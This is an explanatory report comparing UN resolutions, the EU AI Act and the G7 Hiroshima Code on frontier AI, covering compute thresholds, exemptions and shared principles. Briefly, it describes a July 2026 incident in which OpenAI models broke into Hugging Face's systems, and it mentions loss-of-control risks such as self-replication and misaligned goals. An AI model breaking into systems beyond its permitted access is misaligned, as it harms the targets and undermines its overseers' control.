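# How the UN, the EU and the G7 approach the regulation of frontier AI

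## The three bodies and the AI documents they have produced

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They learn from vast amounts of text, images or other data, and can write, program, answer questions and carry out tasks in many fields. People usually use them through a chatbot or some other product. Three international bodies have set out how developers and governments should deal with these models. The European Union (EU) has a law, the AI Act, which binds companies directly. The Group of Seven (G7), an informal group of seven rich democracies and the EU, has a voluntary code of conduct and a questionnaire in which developers report publicly how they follow it. The United Nations (UN) has passed resolutions addressed to governments, set up a scientific panel and begun a yearly meeting on AI governance.

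Much of the difference between these texts comes from what each body is able to do in the first place.

### The European Union and the AI Act

The EU is a union of 27 European states that have transferred part of their law-making to common institutions. The European Commission, its executive, proposes laws. The European Parliament, elected by citizens, and the Council of the EU, made up of national ministers, amend and adopt them. Their strongest instrument is the regulation, which is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States" under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (European Union, 2012). Companies must therefore comply as soon as a regulation's duties start to apply, without any national parliament passing its own law. A directive, by contrast, binds states to a result, and each state writes national law to reach it. According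 to *Regulation*, an entry in the EU's official legal database, EUR-Lex, a regulation addresses abstract categories of persons, not named ones. The AI Act accordingly refers to "providers" and "deployers", and a Californian company that puts a model on the EU market is a provider like any other.

According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act*, the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, negotiators reached a provisional deal on 9 December 2023 after three days of talks, the Council adopted the Act on 21 May 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The first draft had no rules for general-purpose models. Smuha (2025) notes in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council* that legislators added them during the negotiations because generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, had spread quickly.

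That history explains the Act's slightly awkward structure. Its original part sorts *uses* of AI into four levels of risk. It bans a few uses outright, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment and medical diagnosis. Limited-risk systems such as chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and minimal-risk uses such as spam filters and video games face no requirements. A separate chapter covers general-purpose *models*, whatever people use them for. All providers of these models have some duties, mainly to be transparent. Providers of models with "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models, have stricter duties. The remaining chapters cover support for innovation, penalties and the supervising bodies. The most important of these bodies for frontier developers is the AI Office, the part of the Commission that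 supervises general-purpose models. A board of member states, a scientific panel and an advisory forum have supporting roles.

The EU AI Act takes effect in stages. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the first bans apply from February 2025, the duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, and enforcement of those duties from 2 August 2026. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, delayed the main high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini told its clients the day after that date passed. The last date in the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) is 31 December 2030, the deadline for AI components in certain large public IT systems.

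### The G7, the OECD and the Hiroshima Process

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also participates. The French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025) states that the group has "no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members". Each year one of the seven countries holds the presidency, sets the priorities and hosts the meetings. France holds it in 2026 and the United States in 2027. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the G7*, the group works without a treaty and by consensus, so a single member can block wording it opposes.

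The G7 has struggled to reach consensus lately. For two years running, its leaders have ended their summit without a joint communiqué, the long closing statement that used to be the group's main product, according to the Council on Foreign Relations backgrounder *What Does the G7 Do?* They issue shorter statements on single subjects instead, including one on AI and prosperity at Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025. At Évian, France, in June 2026, the leaders discussed safe AI with business executives at a working lunch, which the G7 Research Group includes in its list of summit events.

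Nothing the G7 adopts is legally binding, but the German Federal Ministry of Health's *The Group of Seven* says G7 decisions have considerable political impact, and *G7 Hiroshima Leaders' Communiqué*, from CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain, calls them "politically binding". There is some evidence for this. Kirton's *G7 AI Governance* (2025) puts members' average compliance with their assessed AI commitments at 92%, against 78% for G7 commitments on all subjects. But the AI figure is based on only four commitments, and one of them, from 2019, was easy to meet because it only required members to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI". The commitments also concern governments' own conduct, so the figure does not show whether companies follow a G7 code.

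That code came out of the Hiroshima Process. By Kirton's count, G7 leaders made no commitments on AI before 2018 and few between 2019 and 2022. Then ChatGPT appeared, and six months later the leaders met in Hiroshima. In their communiqué of 20 May 2023, reproduced in *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2023), they told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI and hold discussions by the end of the year. Ministers met in September, and a wider meeting with companies and civil society followed in Kyoto in October. On 30 October, in a statement (G7, 2023), the leaders welcomed the completed guiding principles and the Hiroshima Code, a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.

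In December the ministers combined these into a "Comprehensive Policy Framework". They said in their statement that some elements had already come out earlier in the autumn and that they were now adding the rest. This explains why the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Hiroshima AI Process* dates the framework to 30 October, while Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Hiroshima AI Process* dates it to December.

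The G7 leaders meant the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* partly as a stopgap. It calls on developers to follow its eleven actions "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches", and lets each jurisdiction implement the actions in its own way. The EU chose to do so by statute, but the other members made no promise to pass one.

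The G7 has no staff of its own, so between summits it relies largely on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for its work on AI. The OECD is a Paris-based organisation of 38 mostly rich countries that produces research, statistics and policy standards. Its 2019 AI Principles now have 47 adhering governments, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), and the G7 based the Hiroshima Code on these principles. The OECD secretariat wrote the background report on generative AI for the ministers' working group in 2023. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how organisations apply the Code, a request set out in the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024).

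The result was the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, which opened in February 2025. It consists of structured questions about the eleven actions, which developers answer themselves. The French Foreign Ministry's description of it as a mechanism to "certify" those who apply the Code successfully is therefore too strong. In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a shorter second version, with small and medium-sized firms in mind.

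### The United Nations

The UN has 193 member states, and the General Assembly is the only main organ where all of them sit. Each has one vote, and no state has a veto. Some questions need a two-thirds majority and the rest a simple one, but in practice delegations negotiate a draft until nobody objects, and most resolutions pass without a vote, according to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*. The Assembly is meant to include every member state, so it gives a vote to countries such as China, India and Brazil, which have no seat in the G7 and no say in EU law.

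The General Assembly cannot legislate. Under Article 10 of the UN Charter, it "may make recommendations" to member states or to the Security Council. UNA-UK, a British charity that campaigns for the UN, notes in its guide that the fifteen-member Security Council can bind UN members in matters of peace and security, whereas Assembly resolutions do not bind states. They are also addressed to governments, not companies. If a company ignores an Assembly resolution on AI, neither the company nor its government has broken a rule.

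The Assembly has more authority over the UN itself. It approves the budget and can create new bodies, and creating bodies has so far been its most tangible power on AI. In resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, it established the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to the United Nations. The same resolution provided for the Global Dialogue, the yearly meeting first held in Geneva in July 2026. States had agreed in principle to both a year earlier in the Global Digital Compact, a broad text on digital policy that is part of resolution 79/1.

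The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI in March 2024, without a vote. The United States led the drafting. According to the Better World Campaign's *UN System, Explained* (2025), the resolution drew on a framework that the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, had adopted in 2021. In July 2024, the Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution on helping poorer countries build their AI capacity.

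### Where the memberships overlap

France, Germany and Italy belong to both the EU and the G7. The EU also takes part in the G7 in its own right, as what the Council on Foreign Relations calls a "nonenumerated" member, and is represented by the presidents of the European Council and the Commission. All seven G7 countries and all 27 EU states are members of the UN, while the EU itself is only an observer there. Because of this overlap, the same governments, and sometimes the same officials, often negotiate in more than one of these bodies, under different rules in each.

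The G7, with the European Commission taking part, finished the Hiroshima Code on 30 October 2023, and EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act less than six weeks later. Traces of the Code appear in the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles and create no duties themselves. *Recital 110*, on the dangers of general-purpose models, refers to what "international approaches have so far identified" and then gives a list that matches the Code's almost phrase for phrase, including the last item, a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community".

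### What counts as a frontier model, and which risks the texts name

None of the three bodies uses "frontier model" as its legal or official term. The G7 wrote the Hiroshima Code for "the most advanced AI systems", including the leading foundation models and generative systems. A foundation model is trained broadly so that its developers or others can adapt it to many products. EU law uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other firms can build into their own systems. *Recital 112*, on the unofficial annotated site artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the full definition. The stricter duties apply to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models.

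Both descriptions are relative, so a model at the frontier in 2023 may be ordinary by 2026, and nobody can tell from the wording alone which models qualify at a given time. The EU therefore adds a numerical test based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train the model.

Among the dangers listed in both the Code and Recital 110, those that matter most for frontier models include cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model that is good at reading software can find flaws in it and help an attacker use them, although the G7 noted that the same skill is useful in defence. Both texts also warn that models could lower the "barriers to entry" for these weapons. Making one takes expertise that few people have, and a capable model might supply some of it to people who lack it.

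The third is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The closest entries in the Hiroshima Code are models that copy themselves or train other models, and systems that can control physical equipment and interfere with critical infrastructure. Recital 110 repeats those and adds "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a model might pursue goals its makers and users did not intend.

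The lists also include less dramatic harms, such as discrimination, disinformation and loss of privacy, and the UN began with harms of this kind. According to the Better World Campaign, the 2021 UNESCO framework aimed to keep AI from deepening inequality, threatening human rights or fuelling division and violence. The G7 has meanwhile narrowed its focus towards more dramatic risks. The declaration from its digital ministers' meeting in Paris on 29 May 2026 named design flaws, cybersecurity weaknesses and misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological capabilities (G7, 2026). It did not list self-replication, which had its own line in 2023.

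### Law, code and standard

Three kinds of document recur in this field, and they work on a company in different ways.

The EU's AI Act and the Omnibus that amends it are the only binding laws among the three bodies' texts on frontier AI. A binding law imposes duties on companies whether or not they agree to them, and an authority can act against companies that break those duties.

The Hiroshima Code and the EU Code of Practice of July 2025 are both voluntary, but only the EU code has a law behind it, the AI Act. A developer that does not adopt the Hiroshima Code has no obligations under it. Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline* describes the EU code as a "compliance tool" with which providers of general-purpose models can demonstrate that they meet the Act. A provider that declines to sign still has all its duties under the Act and must find another way to show that it complies.

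Engineers and other specialists in standards organisations write technical standards, which set out agreed ways to test, measure or document something. If a law requires an AI system to be accurate and robust, for example, a standard specifies which tests to run. The European Commission calls standards "voluntary, but decisive for legal certainty", because they show companies what to do and authorities what to check. In 2023 the Commission asked two European organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk AI systems by August 2025, and they missed the date. This helped to postpone parts of the EU's binding AI law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, lists the delay among the reasons why compliance had proved more burdensome than expected.

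The word "recommendations" fits the AI documents of the UN and the G7, but not the EU's AI Act. Article 10 of the UN Charter empowers the General Assembly to make recommendations. The G7's Hiroshima Code uses "should" in most places, "encouraged" in some and "commit" in a few, but its opening paragraph describes the whole as "voluntary guidance". The AI Act is a regulation, and Article 288 TFEU lists recommendations as a separate instrument. EUR-Lex's *EU legal instruments* classes them with opinions as "non-binding, declaratory instruments". A provider that treated the Act as a recommendation and did not comply could be fined.

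### The main documents, 2019 to November 2026

The table includes the OECD and UNESCO texts that the G7 and the General Assembly built on. Two of its fifteen entries impose legal duties on companies.

| Date | Document | Issuer | Legal force | Addressee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019, revised May 2024 | AI Principles | OECD | Non-binding recommendation | Adhering governments; organisations and people that develop or run AI |
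| November 2021 | Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | UNESCO | Non-binding recommendation | UNESCO member states |
| 30 October 2023 | Hiroshima guiding principles and Hiroshima Code | G7 leaders | Voluntary | Developers of advanced AI |
| December 2023 | Hiroshima Comprehensive Policy Framework | G7 digital ministers, then leaders | Political commitment | G7 governments; all who develop or use AI |
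| 21 March 2024 | Resolution 78/265 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | UN General Assembly | Non-binding recommendation | UN member states |
| 13 June 2024 | AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 | European Parliament and Council | Binding law | Providers, deployers and others active on the EU market |
| 1 July 2024 | Resolution 78/311 on AI capacity-building | UN General Assembly | Non-binding recommendation | UN member states |
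| September 2024 | Global Digital Compact, in resolution 79/1 | UN General Assembly | Political commitment | UN member states |
| February 2025 | Reporting Framework for the Hiroshima Code | OECD, at the G7's request | Voluntary | Developers that choose to report |
| June 2025 | Statement on AI for Prosperity | G7 leaders | Political commitment | G7 governments |
| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | European Commission, from a draft by independent experts | Voluntary means of showing compliance with the AI Act | Providers of general-purpose AI models |
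| 26 August 2025 | Resolution 79/325 on the Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | UN General Assembly | Effective within the UN; no duties for companies | The UN and its member states |
| May 2026 | Reporting Framework, version 2.0 | OECD | Voluntary | Developers, deployers and smaller firms that choose to report |
| 29 May 2026 | Declaration on Digital and Technology | G7 digital ministers | Political commitment | G7 governments |
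| 8 July 2026 | Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 | European Parliament and Council | Binding law | Those the AI Act already covers |

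## Which AI models each text covers

Only the EU's AI Act has a numerical test, so a developer can work out in advance whether the strictest rules will apply to its model. A hypothetical developer with a yearly turnover of €20 billion is planning a chatbot based on a new model with 400 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. It will train the model on 15 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments into which developers split text. Because the developer wants customers in the EU, the Act applies to it wherever it has its headquarters. Article 2(1) still has this effect in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended law.

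### General-purpose models and the 10^23 figure

Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act requires a general-purpose model to display "significant generality", a term too vague for a company to check its model against. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore offer a rough test. A model should normally count if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps such as an addition) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

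The threshold of 10^23 FLOP is based on a recital of the Act, which treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general. The Commission looked at eight models of very roughly that size and found that training them had taken between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Its draft had proposed a threshold of 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised it after deciding that several of its low-compute examples, which academic groups and non-profits had trained for research, were not the kind of model the Act was meant for. When the Guidelines came out, the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

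The 10^23 FLOP threshold has exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if it can generate text and took 10^24 FLOP to train, because it does only one job. A model below 10^23 FLOP can still count if it is unusually versatile. The hypothetical developer's chatbot model clearly counts, at 360 times the threshold.

### Systemic risk and the 10^25 figure

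A general-purpose model falls into the stricter class, models with systemic risk, if it has the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models or if the Commission designates it. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

For large language models of the common "dense" type, in which every parameter helps to process every token, the European Commission accepts a simple approximation:

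training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. Running a token forward through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find out how each parameter should change takes about four. For the invented developer's model this gives

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is 3.6 times the threshold. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens comes to

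6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^24 FLOP,

or 60% of it. This smaller model is still a general-purpose model with the basic duties, but the presumption of systemic risk does not apply. The Commission allows an error of 30% in these estimates, and neither result would change with an error of that size. The developer's turnover makes no difference at this stage either.

The formula covers only the training itself, but providers must generally count towards the legal total all the computation that adds to a model's capabilities before release. This includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset, and generating synthetic training data, unless the data is public. A provider that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the computation used for all 100. It can leave out safety testing and experiments that taught its staff something but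 contributed nothing directly to the model.

### Notification, rebuttal and designation

A provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve their chips long before they use them, so the Commission expects them to estimate their training compute before the main training run starts. The invented developer would therefore report "3.6 × 10^25 FLOP" and explain how it calculated the figure before that run began.

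The provider could send arguments against the classification along with its notification. It would have to show, with actual or forecast benchmark results, that the model will not match the most advanced ones. This may get easier over time, because the Commission compares the model with the leaders at the time of notification, not with those of 2023. But the Commission also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold, and 3.6 times the threshold is not a marginal case. Safeguards do not help the provider's case, because the Commission considers that a model that needs them still poses the risk. The duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments and end only if it accepts them.

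The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from the EU's scientific panel (a different body from the UN's). The model's capabilities or impact must be equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists the number of users, scalability and access to tools among the criteria. The model at 6 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore still enter the stricter class if, for example, a large part of Europe came to use it. Six months after a designation, the provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, but it needs new reasons.

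Neither figure seems to have changed in 2026. On 30 July, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gave 10^23 as the current figure, and the law firm's list of the Digital Omnibus's changes included none to the 10^25 threshold. The European Commission's help desk for the Act says the Commission can change that threshold without a new law, and the Commission's *General FAQ* says it "must" do so when technological developments make this necessary. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments thought a change was now necessary, but that the Commission had not committed to one.

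The EU's compliance deadline also depends on a model's release date, even for models trained with the same compute. Wilson Sonsini told clients that providers of models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Scope without a number: the G7 and the UN

The G7 has never given a figure to define "the most advanced AI systems", the phrase used in the Hiroshima Code. The G7 digital ministers' declaration of May 2026 still gave no figure for "advanced AI". In practice each developer decides for itself whether the code applies to it, and the invented developer could plausibly decide either way. That is tolerable in a voluntary code but would not work in a law with fines.

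The UN General Assembly's resolutions are broader still. The March 2024 resolution covers "artificial intelligence systems" in general, from spam filters to frontier models. It addresses governments, so companies don't need to know exactly which systems it covers. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) is narrower. In it, national leaders and the Commission's president proposed an institution that could convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed", but they didn't specify the capabilities or the thresholds.

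### Compute or capability

Those leaders agreed, perhaps unintentionally, with critics of compute thresholds. The European Commission itself calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

The link between compute and capability changes as developers find more efficient ways to train, so a model below 10^25 FLOP today may be more capable than one above it was in 2023. Bigger budgets also push more models above the threshold. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the US think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) cites Epoch AI's count of at least 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025 and a projection of 357 by 2030. Yet the memo lists only seven frontier models in May 2026, which suggests that the EU's threshold already covers several times as many models as the memo counts as frontier.

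California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26, which only a handful of models are believed to have passed. The hypothetical developer's model would fall below it. A higher threshold excludes models that have become ordinary, but it also excludes more of the efficient models that may be dangerous. Sexton points out that neither state has an explicit power like the Commission's to designate a model that falls below the threshold.

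The EU total also leaves out the computation a model uses to produce each answer. A model can often do better on a hard problem if it uses more of this computation to write out a long chain of reasoning, or to try several solutions and pick one. The total does include the training that teaches a model to work this way, but two models with the same training compute can still differ a good deal in what they can do for a user who is willing to pay for more computation per answer.

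A model can also fall below the threshold if it is made by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Suppose another company pays for the invented developer's model to write 5 trillion tokens of private training text, and trains a model with 30 billion parameters on it. The training takes 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Writing the text takes about two operations per token for each parameter of the larger model, or 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, under half the threshold, although the small model may be able to do much of what the large one can. The 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the large model do not count, because the European Commission lets providers leave out the training of "parent" models.

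If the hypothetical developer made the small model itself, the answer would be less clear. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one main training run as the same model, but says techniques such as distillation make the boundary hard to draw.

The case for a compute threshold is mostly practical and fairly good. A developer knows the figure before training starts, when there is no model to test. Compute also combines model size and the amount of data in one number, which even a small company can estimate. A capability threshold requires agreement on which capabilities matter, how to test for them and what score is too high. The Commission did not think it could write a precise list of capabilities even for the basic definition of a general-purpose model, although it may use benchmarks later.

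Defenders of the compute threshold can add that exceeding 10^25 only creates a presumption. Developers can rebut it for an ordinary model above the threshold, and the Commission can designate a capable model below it. Designation is the weaker safeguard because only compute triggers the duty to notify under the current rules, so the Commission or its scientific panel has to discover an efficient but dangerous model without a notification from its developer. Sexton accepts compute as a "workable proxy" but wants legal definitions to be adjustable and, ideally, based on capability. The Act already gives the Commission the powers to do this, but it is unclear whether the Commission will use them quickly enough.

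### Military, research and open-source exemptions

Article 2(3) of the AI Act exempts AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, so a developer that sells the same model to an army and to the public must still comply with the Act for the public version. The General Assembly likewise confined its March 2024 resolution to the non-military domain. The Hiroshima Code has no military exemption, but one is hardly necessary because the code is voluntary.

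The EU's definition leaves out models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The European Commission reads "placing on the market" broadly, which narrows this exemption. It counts a model that a company uses only internally as placed on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU.

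Whether the rules cover in-house models became a practical question in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues from this case that companies cannot assume an in-house model is outside the Act. On the Commission's reading, the Act would probably cover a model that a company needs to run its commercial chatbot, but might not cover one used only in experiments. This distinction is awkward because an experimental model can do as much damage. The Hiroshima Code avoids this gap, at least on paper, because it asks developers to deal with risks throughout development, including before release.

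Open-source models get a partial exemption in the EU. Their providers do not have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU do not need a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Under the European Commission's criteria, a model qualifies only if anyone is free to use, change and redistribute it and its parameters are public. Licences that forbid commercial use or require large companies to pay do not qualify, but narrow restrictions for safety reasons are acceptable.

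These exemptions do not apply to a model with systemic risk. If the hypothetical developer published its 400-billion-parameter model for free, its duties would not change, though the 100-billion-parameter model could qualify for the exemptions. The G7 imposes no duties, so it has no exemptions. Its ministers have tried to agree on terms for different "degrees of openness", because developers use "open" to mean quite different things.

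### Companies that modify someone else's model

Most companies that work with frontier models adapt one that another company trained. The European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if it changes the original significantly. As a rough test, a change is significant if it took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the hypothetical developer's model, the threshold would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Very few companies could afford that much compute, and the Commission concedes that few modifications currently qualify.

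If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the cutoff becomes a third of the legal threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. Oddly, a company that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to adapt the hypothetical developer's model would become a provider only if the developer kept its compute secret. A modifier that exceeds the cutoff on a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties for the new version, but its documentation only has to cover its changes.

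Compute is probably a worse guide to the risk of a modification than to the risk of a whole model. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes little computation and can raise the risk considerably. The Commission's underlying criterion, a significant change in "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk", is broad enough to include such fine-tuning, but the one-third test would miss it. The Hiroshima Code and the General Assembly's resolutions contain no rule on when someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it.

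## The principles all three endorse and what they leave unsettled

The UN, the EU and the G7 cover very different sets of models, but all three say in much the same words that AI should be safe, transparent and accountable, and should respect human rights. Most of this shared vocabulary appears in seven texts.

The oldest of the shared principles are the five AI Principles in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They cover inclusive growth and sustainable development, the rule of law and human rights, transparency, safety, and accountability. The OECD revised the text in 2024, partly because of generative AI. Among other things, it added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that shows "undesired behaviour". The text is non-binding, but the OECD expects adhering governments to do their best to follow it.

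UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which dates from November 2021, is longer, with four values and ten principles, and in places more specific. All 193 member states adopted it, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*. They agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance and that, as a rule, people should not leave life-and-death decisions to it.

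The G7 based the Hiroshima Code on the eleven principles in its *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*. Three UN texts followed in 2024: resolution 78/265, whose wording is in *UNGA Resolution A/78/L.49* (2024) on AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies; resolution 78/311, the General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024); and the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*. The European Commission's *Article 1* states the aims of the EU's AI Act, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 27* lists seven ethical principles that a Commission-appointed expert group wrote in 2019.

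The table shows which of seven common principles each text contains, with a few quoted words for each. The last row covers only the AI Act's stated aims and the expert group's principles, not the duties the Act imposes.

| Text | Human rights | Human oversight | Safety | Transparency | Accountability | Fair access | Sustainable development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | "rule of law, human rights" | "human agency and oversight" | "robust, secure and safe" | "responsible disclosure" | "accountable for the proper functioning" | benefits "broadly and fairly shared" | "environmental sustainability" |
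| UNESCO Recommendation | "human rights and fundamental freedoms" | "ultimate human responsibility" | "ecosystem safety and security" | "transparency and explainability" | "auditability and traceability" | "inclusive access for all" | "sustainable societies" |
| G7 Hiroshima principles | "human rights, due process" | None | "safety and security of systems" | "transparency reports" | "increase accountability" | None | "Sustainable Development Goals" |
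| Resolution 78/265, AGORA copy | "respected, protected and promoted" | "promoting human oversight" | "safe, secure and trustworthy" | "transparency, predictability, reliability" | "redress and accountability" | "inclusive and equitable access" | "all 17 Sustainable Development Goals" |
| UN General Assembly resolution 78/311 | "protection of human rights" | None | "safe, secure and trustworthy" | Only "explainable" | None | "equitable and inclusive access" | "all 17 Sustainable Development Goals" |
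| United Nations Compact | "international human rights law" | "effective human oversight" | "safe, secure and trustworthy" | "transparent" | "accountable" | benefits "fairly distributed" | "rooted in the 2030 Agenda" |
| AI Act aims, European Commission and artificialintelligenceact.eu | "fundamental rights" | "human agency and oversight" | "health, safety" | "harmonised transparency rules" | "accountability" | None | Only "environmental protection" |

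Human rights and safety appear in every row, but human oversight is missing from the Hiroshima principles, which is odd for a text about the most advanced systems. Where oversight does appear, it can mean fairly little. The General Assembly's example in 78/265 is the review of automated decisions, which would help someone whose loan application a computer has turned down. The OECD's 2024 clause on overriding and shutting down a system comes closer to addressing loss of control.

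The UN bodies endorse fair access as a principle, as does the OECD, more loosely. The word "access" appears in the Hiroshima principles only in the phrase "access controls", the measures that keep intruders away from a model.

### How the wording travelled

The definition of an "AI system" is the clearest case of copying. The OECD rewrote its definition on 8 November 2023 to cover systems that generate content, a month before EU negotiators reached their deal on the AI Act. The Act's definition, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 1 Subject matter*, shares 29 consecutive words with the OECD's, from "for explicit or implicit objectives" to "virtual environments". The EU may also have influenced the OECD's definition, since it takes part in the OECD's work and the OECD says it changed "real" environments to "physical" ones partly to align with unnamed "other international processes".

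The G7 also reused the OECD's phrasing in its guiding principles. Its request that developers enable traceability "in relation to datasets, processes, and decisions" and its phrase "responsible stewardship of trustworthy and human-centric AI" are both almost identical to the OECD's wording.

Resolution 78/265 draws on more varied sources. Its preamble takes note of UNESCO's Recommendation, and its central sentence on human rights is UNESCO's, with "AI" spelled out. The practical measures in paragraph 6 seem to come from the G7. Six consecutive items, (b) to (g), follow Hiroshima principles 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7 in that order, and the one on labelling AI-generated content repeats the phrase "reliable content authentication and provenance mechanisms". The preamble credits neither the G7 nor the OECD. The United States introduced the draft and presumably saw little to gain from telling the UN's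 193 member states that part of it came from the G7.

Under the G7's third Hiroshima principle, developers should publicly report what their systems can and cannot do. The later UN version omits the developer's report and instead calls on governments to promote "public awareness and understanding" of these capabilities and limits.

Later General Assembly texts reuse wording from earlier ones. The Chinese-led resolution 78/311 repeats the American-led definition of trustworthy AI but omits its final words, "privacy preserving, sustainable development oriented, and responsible". The Compact repeats the same eleven stages of an AI system's life, from "pre-design" to "decommissioning". The OECD is therefore a direct source for the G7 and, very probably, for the EU's definition, while its influence on the UN texts is mostly indirect.

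### "Human-centric"

None of the three bodies defines "human-centric" in these texts, and each puts it in different company.

Article 1 of the AI Act cites the fundamental rights in the EU's Charter, then lists the kinds of rules the Act contains, including prohibitions, requirements and rules on enforcement. UNESCO's members agreed that AI should not be used for social scoring, but they apply their Recommendation "on a voluntary basis", whereas a company that ignores the EU's ban on certain forms of social scoring breaks the law.

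In their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), the G7 leaders said they wanted to protect "shared principles including the rule of law and democratic values". Under the guiding principles, organisations should not develop or deploy advanced AI that undermines democratic values, and the G7 calls such systems "not acceptable". The G7 gives no test for identifying these systems, so each developer has to judge its own product.

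Resolution 78/311 does not mention democracy. In it, the Assembly called for a "people-centred, inclusive and development-oriented information society" and emphasised that member states should have equal opportunities to design, develop and use AI. The EU's fundamental rights, by contrast, belong to individuals, who can invoke them against a company or a government. The resolution's commitment is also weak, because technology transfer is to take place "on mutually agreed terms", which lets whoever owns the technology refuse, and the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to report on poorer countries' difficulties "within existing resources".

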